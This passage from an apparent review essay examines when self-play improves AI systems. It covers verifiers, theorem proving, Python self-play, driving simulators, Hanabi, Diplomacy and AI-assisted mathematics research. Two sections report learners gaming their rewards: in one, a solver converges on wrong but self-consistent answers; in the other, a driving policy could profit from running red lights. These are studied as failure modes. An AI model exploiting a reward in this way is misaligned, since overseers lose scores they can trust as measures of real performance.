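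In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) examine whether such a system could in principle keep improving. They represent all theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if every prover of a given type succeeds about equally often on both. In each round, the conjecturer moves from the previous round's theorems to their neighbours, and the prover trains on the new set.

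Their main result requires the network to be well connected. For every finite set A of theorems, there must be enough links leading out of it:

κ · |∂A| ≥ deg(A)

Here |∂A| is the number of links that lead out of the set A, deg(A) is the sum of the number of links at each theorem in A, and κ is a constant. If this holds, along with assumptions about how well the prover learns, the number of theorems it can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

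A tree in which every branch keeps splitting meets the condition, because a large share of the links in any finite part lead outwards. A square grid does not meet it, because a block of n × n points has 4n links leading out and a total degree of 4n², so the share of outward links falls towards zero as the block grows. The proof does not establish whether real mathematics resembles the tree or the grid.

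The number of theorems can also grow without much gain in understanding, for example if the prover learns to do ever longer sums. Chen and Li therefore propose a measure of diversity that counts both the theorems the prover knows and those within a few links of them. If two provers each know six theorems, the one whose theorems are spread over two areas of mathematics can reach more new ones. Their improved conjecturer chooses practice theorems to increase this measure.

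Exponential growth in theory is compatible with the ceiling that Bailey and colleagues estimated. A prover could keep learning to prove new theorems without getting closer to proving a particular list of hard ones, much as happened when their conjecturer had no access to the unsolved problems.

### Absolute Zero: problems made from programs

In programming, the computer that runs the code can be the verifier. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model write problems about short Python programs and then solve them. Every problem comes from a program, an input and the output that the program produces. For example, this program removes duplicates from a list and sorts it:

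```
def f(x):
    return sorted(set(x))
```

With the input [3, 1, 3], it returns [1, 3]. The system can hide any of the three parts:

| Type of problem | What the solver sees | What it has to find | How Python checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | The output, [1, 3] | Compares it with the real output |
| Abduction | Program and output | An input that works, such as [3, 1, 3] or [1, 3] | Runs the program on that input |
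| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program | Tests it on further inputs |

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input. Python runs the program twice, and the system keeps the problem only if both runs finish without errors and give the same output. It also rejects programs that use certain risky packages. For induction, the proposer takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds.

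The system starts with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The "zero" in its name applies only to this stage of training. The underlying model had already learned from vast amounts of human writing and code, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random weights.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the model on standard coding and mathematics problems, none of which it had seen in self-play:

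| Model, all with about 7 billion parameters | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before self-play | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same model after self-play | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained on 57,000 curated problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the developer's general assistant | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |

The model improved most in mathematics, although it had practised only on programs. Part of this gain may have come from ability the model already had, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from the same family, scored almost as high. Larger models gained more, with a 3-billion-parameter version improving by 5.7 points overall and a 14-billion-parameter version by 13.2. Llama 3.1, from another family, gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on problems supplied by people.

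Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether self-play had taught a model to solve new problems or only made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They gave the original model and the self-play model many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt will almost certainly solve a problem at least once in 256 attempts. The self-play model did better than the original when both had few attempts, but with many attempts the original caught up and was slightly ahead, though not by a statistically significant margin.

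The result suggests that self-play mostly made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce. A solver trained this way can learn only from its own correct answers, and it has no tree search to find answers it would rarely suggest. Chae and colleagues tested only the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, so the limit may not apply to other systems. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, however, simpler practice problems helped the solver with theorems that had remained unproved under ordinary training.

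Chae and colleagues also tried rewarding the proposer most for problems with a 50% solve rate. This lowered accuracy by 2%, so the exact shape of the reward was probably not the main reason for Absolute Zero's gains.

### What happens without the filter

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, found that training depended on the requirement that a program give the same output twice. They had a 4-billion-parameter model write Python programs and predict their output, with and without this requirement. They also varied what the model learned from.

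Some solvers earned reward for predicting the true output, and others for agreeing with their own other attempts. The proposer earned more when the solver got more answers wrong, judged against either the true output or the output that the proposer had claimed. These are the final accuracies, along with those from a control experiment in a much simpler language:

| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's standard | Python | Simple language |
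|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Truth | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | True output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Truth | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Truth | Claimed output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the filter, the model learned Python well even when its reward ignored the true outputs. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 0.01 under every reward that Pu and colleagues tried.

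The solver can raise its reward by agreeing with itself more often, without getting more answers right. It answers each problem 16 times, and each answer earns a reward equal to the share of the 16 answers that match it. Suppose the correct answer is 5, and the solver answers 7 ten times and 5 six times. Each 7 earns 10/16, or 0.625, while each 5 earns 0.375. The average is about 0.53, and training favors answers that earn more than the average, so 7 becomes more likely and 5 less likely. As 7 becomes more common, its reward rises further. Once all 16 answers are 7, each earns the maximum reward of 1, and training cannot correct the mistake because the rewards no longer differ.

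In the unfiltered Python runs with this reward, the gap between agreement and accuracy reached almost 1 within about 200 steps, meaning that the solver's answers nearly always agreed with each other and were nearly always wrong. Agreement was also easiest on problems without a clear answer, so these earned more reward than good problems did.

Agreement can help when the correct answer is already more common than any particular wrong one, because the same process then makes the correct answer more common still. This may be why agreement worked with the filter, which removed problems with no definite answer. Python was still a verifier in those runs, but it checked the problems, not the solver's answers.

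Rewarding the solver for predicting the true output failed for a different reason. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on incidental details of how the computer ran them. For example, Python can print a set of words in a different order each time it runs the same program. Even a solver that understands the program cannot predict the order, so it learns nothing useful from the reward.

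The control experiment separated these two causes. Pu and colleagues invented a language with 15 operations, such as addition and finding the larger of two numbers, in which every expression that runs gives exactly one whole number. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for truth stayed near their starting accuracy, while those rewarded for agreement fell well below it. The reward for agreement can therefore cause collapse even when every valid problem has a clear answer. The reward for truth caused collapse only in Python, where some valid problems had no clear answer.

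The control is better evidence about collapse than about learning, because the filtered runs' scores rose only from about 0.53 to between 0.60 and 0.63, a small gain on a test of 150 questions.

Pu and colleagues also let some of the rejected Python programs through, using the reward for agreement. Accuracy was 0.674 with a strict filter, 0.668 when 5% of the rejected programs got through, and 0.651 at 20%, but only 0.004 at 40%. At 5%, accuracy was almost unchanged, but the gap between reward and accuracy on the training problems had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44. In another run, they used a strict filter for 150 steps and then let 5% through. Accuracy stayed close to that of the strict run until about step 400, but by step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict run.

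A strict filter kept training stable, but late in the run fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the training pool. The solver learned for a while from older problems and stopped improving after about 440 steps. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside, which would make the system less dependent on self-play.

### Saved states as a verifier

Some tasks that seem hard to check become checkable when the proposer completes them first. Liu and colleagues' system, Explorer-Zero, trains agents in simulated environments, such as a household or a set of phone apps. The proposer explores the environment, completes a task and saves the resulting state. The solver then starts where the proposer started and succeeds if it reaches a state that matches the saved one. The proposer can also save states along the way, so the solver earns partial reward for completing part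 of a long task.

In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, a 30-billion-parameter agent completed 59.7% of test tasks after this training, compared with 62.7% after training on human-written tasks. Liu and colleagues extended self-play beyond proofs and short programs and kept an automatic check. The method works only where a computer can save and compare the relevant states, so it would not help a program judge an essay.

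### Gains without a verifier

Two systems from 2026 reportedly improve without a verifier. This would challenge the claim that self-play needs outcomes that are easy to check, but "self-play" has a different meaning in this work.

In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) trained a model separately for each target programming problem. The training had no way to check solutions to the target, so the proposer wrote easier, related problems for practice. One target was to find the greatest common divisor of certain groups of numbers, and a practice problem was to find the largest number that divides at least K members of a list.

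For each practice problem, the proposer first wrote a Python program that solved it, then wrote a problem statement and test inputs to fit. Running this program gave the correct outputs, and the solver earned reward only if its own program produced the same outputs. Self-play therefore used a verifier for the solver's training problems. The system shows that practice on checkable problems can help with a related problem that nobody can check.

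To measure success, the researchers had the trained model write eight programs for each target problem and ran them against the benchmark's official tests. The share of correct programs rose by 35 percentage points when the model had no help in choosing among its answers. Most of the gain came in the first ten training steps, after which performance was flat. Performance barely improved on problems that the original model solved in at most 10% of attempts. Yoshiyama and colleagues conclude that the method makes a model more consistent on problems it can already solve some of the time.

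*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the claim more directly, because it trains on open-ended requests such as giving advice or writing a story. A proposer writes both a request and a hint for answering it. The solver, called the generator, answers once with the hint and once without it. Training then makes the generator favour the kind of answer it gave with the hint, even when no hint is available.

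The proposer's reward depends on how much the hint changes the generator's view of its original answer. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and give each possible next token a probability. The signal, δ, is the average over the answer's tokens of:

log P(token without the hint) − log P(token with the hint)

If a token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25 when the model sees the hint, that token contributes log 2, or about 0.69. The proposer gets more reward for hints that make the original answer less likely, with deductions for long hints and repetitive questions. Before training the generator, Huang and colleagues discard the half of the examples with the largest shifts, partly because some of those hints may give away the answer.

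This signal measures change rather than quality, and a misleading hint could also make a good answer less likely. Huang and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method can approach the best possible performance, but the proof assumes that answers given with hints are better most of the time, which the training loop does not check.

They tested G-Zero on seven scores: one for conversation, four overlapping measures of following instructions, and two from a mathematics contest. The average rose as follows:

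| Model | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 33.95 | 34.96 | 35.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.77 | 43.08 | 43.90 |

More than half of Qwen's total gain came from mathematics, although only about a tenth of its training examples were mathematical. This suggests that training on open-ended requests can improve reasoning elsewhere. The evidence for better open-ended writing is weaker, because Huang and colleagues trained without a judge but still needed another language model to score the conversations. Llama's conversation score rose from 24.12 to 27.86, while Qwen's fell from 8.94 to 8.47.

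G-Zero is therefore evidence that self-play can produce small gains without a verifier, but two rounds are too few to show that the gains last. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) gives one indication of how longer runs might go. In it, two models repeatedly trained on answers they had labelled themselves. By the third round, the larger model's average score on mathematics tests had risen from 45.3 to 50.6 and the smaller one's from 37.1 to 40.3, but further rounds brought little improvement or made the models worse.

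## What the successes have in common

Self-play has mostly succeeded where the rules are fixed and outcomes are quick to obtain and easy to check, but these successes share other features that may matter as much. Three more cases help to separate these features. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained programs for Hanabi, a cooperative card game. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DORA for Diplomacy, a board game of temporary alliances. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a driving policy in a traffic simulator called Gigaflow.

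| Case | Rules | What decides the outcome | Cost of one trial | Source of variety | Human input left | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program | Fixed | Mostly its own look-ahead, anchored by a piece count | 30 seconds per move | Changes to Alpha's formula | List of 38 terms, piece count | Above-average amateur |
| TD-Gammon | Fixed | Rules | About 6 seconds per game | Dice | Hand-made features | Close to the best players |
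| AlphaGo Zero | Fixed | Rules | About 80 seconds per game | Random choices, noise in the search | Rules, board symmetry, settings | Superhuman |
| AlphaZero (chess) | Fixed | Rules | About 4 seconds of one chip's time per game | Random choices, noise in the search | Rules, encoding of moves | Beat the leading engine of the time |
| Lean system with a guide | Lean's logic | Lean | One written proof and a check | New problems related to unsolved ones | Pre-trained model, 3,323 problems, guide's instructions | Estimated ceiling of 67% of the problems |
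| Absolute Zero | Python | Python | One answer and a short program run | Programs the model writes | Pre-trained model, three types of problem | Average score up from 40.2 to 50.4 |
| Hanabi programs | Fixed | Rules | One simulated game | Shuffled cards | Rules | 24 points out of 25 with itself, under 3 with strangers |
| DORA (Diplomacy) | Fixed | Rules | One simulated game, with a search every turn | Random orders, search for new ones | Rules | Superhuman with two players, below average among seven |
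| Gigaflow (driving) | Simulated physics, with varying details | A formula with nine terms | Under $5 per million km | Random vehicles, goals, driving styles and traffic lights | Maps, physics, the formula | Best scores on three simulated benchmarks |

TD-Gammon's time is for the early network with 40 hidden units, and AlphaGo Zero's assumes 200 moves per game.

In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024), who leads Google DeepMind, listed three features that make a problem suitable for AI: a huge number of combinations to search, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Go has all three, and the list resembles Samuel's criteria from 1959. The huge search space explains why other methods struggle, but self-play doesn't need one, since the noughts-and-crosses program learned to block after a single loss. Judging by the table, five conditions might matter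 for self-play: known rules, an indisputable outcome, trials that take little time and computation, players with opposed interests, and enough variety in training.

### Driving, where rules vary and nobody wins

Road traffic has no winner, and its rules differ from place to place. Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, and a single neural network controls every road user. Each one gets a random destination on one of eight synthetic maps and receives the positions and speeds of its nearest neighbours, but not their destinations. Every 0.3 seconds, the network chooses how to change each road user's forward and sideways acceleration.

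The simulator replaces the roads, vehicle physics, cameras and other sensors, and copies of the network replace human traffic. The reward replaces human demonstrations, with terms for reaching the goal, collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, lane keeping, progress, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light, and time taken.

Each road user has its own random weights for these terms, so some drive cautiously, others often run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The vehicles also differ in size, top speed and response to the controls. Traffic lights have random timings, and in a fifth of the training episodes they are all off. The learner therefore never faces one fixed set of rules. It needs only a program that computes what happens next, within a range of variation that people chose beforehand. The learner doesn't need to know the rules either, since MuZero's search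 worked without them.

After 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, Gigaflow's policy beat the best specialised program on each of three benchmarks. Two of these use recorded real-world scenes, although the policy had never trained on human driving. On one of those two, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that only five were both avoidable and its own fault. The result is hard to repeat. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, a 2026 study, followed the same broad approach with other software and several major changes, and its policies did not match Gigaflow's.

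The computer can calculate each term of the reward exactly, but people can still dispute whether the total measures good driving. Even the benchmarks use different standards. One penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while another ignores red lights and strongly rewards progress. Self-play therefore doesn't need an outcome that everyone agrees on, at least to do well on such benchmarks.

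Driving still had a verifier in the form of the reward formula, and people had to prevent the learner from exploiting it. Red lights in Gigaflow last at most ten seconds because a longer wait could make running the light more rewarding. The verifier can also have a smaller role. In Pu and colleagues' Python experiment, it only had to filter the problems.

### The price of a million trials

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run. At 200 moves per game and 0.4 seconds per move, this is about 12 years of thinking time, so DeepMind had to run about 1,500 games at once to finish in three days.

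If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games were instead an experiment that took ten hours, running them in sequence would take about 5,600 years. Finishing them in three days would require running about 680,000 experiments at all times. But they couldn't all run in parallel, because each round depends on the results of the previous one. AlphaGo Zero's games amount to 196 batches of 25,000. Even if 25,000 laboratories each ran one experiment per batch, 196 rounds of ten hours would take 82 days.

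Gigaflow shows how much a simulator can save. At under $5 per million km, the whole run of 1.6 billion km costs less than $8,000 in rented computing. American drivers average one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, so they would have about 1,900 over that distance on real roads. A policy that starts with random actions would have far more.

The policy needed much of this experience. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of a highway to merge into one. After 100 million steps of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on one side could get past the obstruction. All of them got past reliably only after 100 billion steps. Most experience taught the network very little, because ordinary driving soon became predictable. Discarding about 80% of the steps before updating the network more than doubled the speed of training.

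Trials do not have to be quick if the learner needs only a few. Samuel's program improved over a few dozen slow games, with a great deal of human help. The practical limit is therefore total computing time, the time per trial multiplied by the number of trials the learner needs. Human knowledge can reduce the number of trials, as can a better network design like the one Schraudolph and colleagues used in Go.

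### Hanabi and the problem of strangers

Programs can improve without opposed interests, since theorem provers have no opponent and Hanabi players all want the same result. Opposed interests matter more when a program plays with or against players it did not train with, because an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game is safe against any opponent, while a strategy in a cooperative game can be perfect with one partner and useless with another.

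Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game of ten levers. Two players each choose a lever separately and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two copies of a program that train together soon settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. But nothing in the rules distinguishes those nine levers, so a program that trained separately may have settled on any of them. Two programs trained separately therefore match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would score 0.9 every time if both chose the tenth lever, but ordinary self-play avoids it because it is worth less.

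Hanabi has the same problem on a larger scale. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see everyone's cards except their own. They use a limited supply of hints to tell each other about colours or numbers, and try to build five stacks of cards in order, for up to 25 points. Three mistakes end the game. Good players give hints extra meaning through conventions, and programs trained by self-play develop their own. One program used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while a program from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

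Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, makes such arbitrary agreements useless in training. The program still plays with a copy of itself, but other-play randomly relabels the colours for each player in every game, so only conventions that don't depend on a particular colour work. In the lever game, relabelling the levers leaves only the tenth recognisable, so the program learns to choose it.

The researchers trained 12 programs with each method, varying the network's design and the random starting point, and then paired them with one another:

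| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with separately trained programs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In the extra task, each program predicted whether each of its own cards was playable, safe to discard or neither. This probably helped because it made the programs rely more on information about the cards and less on private signals. All four methods look almost equally good in the first column, so a researcher who tested programs only with their training partners would miss the problem.

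Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two programs. The players averaged 15.75 points with a program trained using other-play and the extra task, and 9.15 with a leading self-play program. The sample is small, but the other-play program did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on only three. The self-play program had averaged 20.99 with programs that differed from it only in their random starting point, so playing well with similar programs did not make it a good partner for people.

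A later method, off-belief learning, reduced the dependence on conventions further. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in the three-player game, other-play's average score fell from 23.98 among copies to 17.36 among separately trained programs. A version of off-belief learning that uses no conventions scored lower among copies, at 20.52, but its average dropped only to 20.41 among separately trained programs.

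### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a cleaner test because the same method succeeded in one version of the game and failed in another. Players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and try to control 18 of its 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together. In the "no-press" version, they can't send messages. An attack often needs support from another unit, possibly an ally's, and the supporting order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports.

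If nobody reaches 18 centres, each player's score is the square of the number they hold, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Players with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. The scores always add up to 100%, so the seven-player game is zero-sum overall, but two players can still both gain while a third loses.

DORA started from random networks and learned only by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. It looks one turn ahead instead of using a tree search, and estimates an equilibrium among a limited set of promising orders for each player. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, it averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after an adjustment for luck. Like KataGo, it was still exploitable, and a program trained against it won about 90% of games.

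DORA learned to play well, but only with players who shared its conventions. With seven players, an average score is one seventh, or 14.3%. Bakhtin and colleagues placed one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games, and DORA scored only 11.0%. A single SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. Two DORAs from separate training runs also did badly with each other. A single copy of one among six copies of the other scored 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which was outnumbered.

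The number of players does not fully explain this, because self-play has worked well in six-player poker. Poker players seldom need to coordinate, whereas an ally in Diplomacy has to anticipate which attack to support. Allies may have several equally good ways to divide the work, and an outsider who expects a different one will coordinate poorly with them.

A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept self-play but tied it to human behaviour. They first trained a policy τ to imitate people. Their new program, Diplodocus, then looks for a policy π that maximises

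u(π) − λ · KL(π, τ)

where u is the expected score and the KL term measures how far π departs from the human policy. AlphaGo Zero's search follows a similar formula, but its penalty is for departing from the network's own current policy. Here the human policy stays fixed throughout training.

Suppose people choose plan A 90% of the time and plan B 10%, and B is worth 0.01 more. With λ = 0.1, the best π still chooses A 89% of the time, because the small gain doesn't justify leaving the human convention. With λ = 0.001, it nearly always chooses B. Diplodocus models the other players with a range of λ values, some high, but uses a low λ for itself. It therefore predicts fairly human play from them but searches for the most profitable response.

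The researchers tested several programs in a mixed population of bots, and some of them in a tournament where each game had one bot and six people:

| Program | Use of human games | Score among bots | Score among people | Tournament rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% | 32nd of 43 |
| DNVI | Starting point for self-play | 15% | – | – |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point, and a fixed source of candidate orders in training | 20% | – | – |
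| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty throughout | 29% | 26% | 3rd |
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty throughout | 28% | 27% | 1st |

Starting from human play was not enough, because continued self-play drifted away from it. The tournament does not prove that Diplodocus was better than the best people, since its scores have a standard error of four percentage points, but Diplodocus outscored DORA by much more than that. Fixed rules and a perfect verifier were therefore not sufficient for success with human players.

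### Thirty minutes of human driving

Drivers also have to coordinate with strangers. Gigaflow's policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, but this was in a simulation where every other driver was a copy of it, set to put safety first, so the result is little evidence of how it would drive among people. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies departure from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using such policies on real roads.

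Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human data a driving policy needs. Their reward was much simpler than Gigaflow's: +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. It doesn't penalise reversing all the way or driving on the wrong side. As in Diplodocus, they trained a network to imitate people and then penalised the self-play policy for departing from it. The policy trained on about 63 years of simulated driving in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

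They then put each policy in control of one car, while the other road users repeated recorded human movements:

| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Trips completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with human data | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
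| Imitation, then fine-tuning | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Training on half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the policy left the road more often, so the share of trips it completed safely hardly changed. The data more clearly improved how the policy drove. It left more space and gave way at intersections, whereas a policy trained without the data rushed to its destination and squeezed through narrow gaps. The share of at-fault collisions above 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

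The recorded road users could not react to the car, so this is only a rough test of coordination. Cornelisse and colleagues and the Gigaflow team both worked entirely in simulation and leave open how well their policies would transfer to roads. Gigaflow's cars also receive exact descriptions of their surroundings, while real cars have cameras. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) narrows this gap with a fast simulator that draws simplified images from the driver's viewpoint, and argues that photorealism is unnecessary. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the self-driving truck company PlusAI describes how it uses self-play to prepare its trucks for rare combinations of hazards, but a company's account of its own product is weak evidence that the training works on real roads.

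### How much variety is enough

All the cases in the table have some source of variety. Gigaflow even adds drivers who sometimes fail to see other vehicles or brake for no reason. Other-play also adds variety by making the program cope with a partner who uses different labels.

Random exploration can miss useful moves when there are too many to try. A Diplomacy player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders. In one position the DORA team describes, France is safe except against two of Austria's combinations, and random sampling would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA therefore makes small changes to orders that already look good, usually affecting neighbouring units, and keeps any that work better. In two-player Diplomacy, training without a search for new orders produced a program rated 927 Elo. Adding random orders raised the rating to 956, and adding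 small changes to good orders instead raised it to 1,023.

The variety also has to resemble what the program will meet later. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies only among recorded human traffic. These policies had at-fault collision rates of 0.2% to 0.3% in that traffic, but 0.8% to 1.2% among copies of themselves. Gigaflow is unrealistic in a different way, because its pedestrians and cyclists follow the same equations of motion as its cars. *SHRED* (2026) gives each type of road user its own rewards, goals and way of moving. *TerraZero* (2026) also criticises Gigaflow for using only synthetic maps.

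Varied training is probably necessary, but it is hard to judge whether training is varied enough because a shortage may show up only after a failure. KataGo's training seemed varied enough for three years, until another program beat it using a loop of stones.

### Rewording the claim

The original claim, that self-play works only where rules are fixed and outcomes are quick to obtain and easy to check, is too strict about rules and omits the question of whom or what the program will face after training. A version that fits these cases better is:

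*Self-play keeps improving a program only where a computer can work out what follows from each action and score the result, where the learner can afford as many trials as it needs, and where it cannot keep raising its score without getting better at the task. The improvement extends reliably only to situations and partners like those in training.*

The first sentence allows for Gigaflow's changing traffic rules and disputable reward, and for slow trials when a few are enough. It also covers the collapses in Python, where the solver kept raising its score by agreeing with itself. The second sentence covers Hanabi, Diplomacy and KataGo. An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game would be an exception, but neither KataGo nor DORA played close to one.

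Most of the evidence for this version of the claim comes from comparing systems that differ in many ways at once. The filter experiment and the two versions of Diplomacy are exceptions, because the researchers changed much less between success and failure. Sustained improvement over many rounds without a computed score would refute the claim, but G-Zero's small gains over two rounds fall well short of that. The hardest condition to apply is that the learner can't raise its score in other ways, because people often discover a loophole only after a program has used it.

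## What this implies for research

A Go program gets its opponent, its rules and its final score from the game. A program that practised research by self-play would need substitutes for all three, and their quality depends on the kind of research:

| | Go | Proving a stated theorem | Making a model cheaper to train | Judging whether an AI system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In place of the opponent | A copy of the program | Open problems, or a proposer | The best method so far | Perhaps a second system that looks for flaws |
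| In place of the rules | The rules of Go | Lean's logic | A computer that runs the code | Nothing that covers future situations |
| In place of the final score | The winner | A proof that Lean accepts | Training time, or errors on new data | People's judgment |

The last column belongs to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

Most projects mix work that a computer can score with work that it can't. *TastyBench*, a post about measuring research judgment in language models, separates strategic taste (choosing a problem) from tactical taste (choosing how to attack it). A timer or a set of test data can often show whether a tactical choice was good. Chen and colleagues rank the signals a system can learn from, with proof checkers at the top and the system's own opinion of its work at the bottom, and observe that stronger signals go with stronger self-improvement.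 They treat deciding what deserves evaluation as a separate problem. A better verifier doesn't solve it, because someone has to choose a question before a verifier is useful.

A checkable result can come from a shallow idea or a deep one. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that improved a small program for graphics processors by more than 15% over the best human versions, using much the same strategy as they did. The post also describes Muon, a method people invented while competing to train a small language model as fast as possible, which cut the training time by 21%. Anyone can confirm either gain by timing it, but Muon took original research.

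Several studies from 2026 show how well AI systems do research with and without a score. These systems are not known to have been trained by self-play, so the studies test how much checking matters, not whether self-play works.

### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model worked on about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372 of them. OpenAI counts 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. On average, a result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. One paper, which took more effort than usual, proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously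 excluded only a thin, narrowing sliver of the region where zeros might lie.

The Riemann hypothesis, which places all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function on a single line, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proved it with help from internal versions of Claude. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

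Fewer than half of OpenAI's manuscripts came with computer-checked proofs. About 45% had some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about Lean, and 42% had a complete certificate, according to Leech and colleagues. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error had no Lean code.

A correct Lean proof may prove less than the paper it accompanies. According to the Xena post, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the Lean code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main result. For example, one paper settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the Lean code covered every main result. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the papers, the release notes warned that some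 results without Lean proofs could have issues.

The results without Lean code complicate the argument that checking explains the progress in mathematics. More than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, yet by mid-November OpenAI had withdrawn only three. The model can evidently write good proofs without a computer to check each one. Checkable problems may still have mattered in its training, but OpenAI has not described that training in enough detail to tell.

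Checking is also becoming easier. Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers in Lean. Verification still doesn't show which theorems are worth proving, and people chose the open problems that OpenAI's model worked on. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects the new proofs to lead to further results and some practical uses if mathematicians come to understand the ideas in them or leave that work to AI as well.

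### AI research with a score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. Its eight AI research tasks included selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. The model could see its score on one set of data, but its final score came from a hidden set, so it gained nothing by fitting the visible set too closely.

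Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost about $280, and an expert's cost about $9,100. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of the computing they used, have doubled only about every 15 months.

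None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature. Neither did the experts' submissions, so the tasks or the time limit may have left little room for invention. The experts were better than the models at recognising chance results. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

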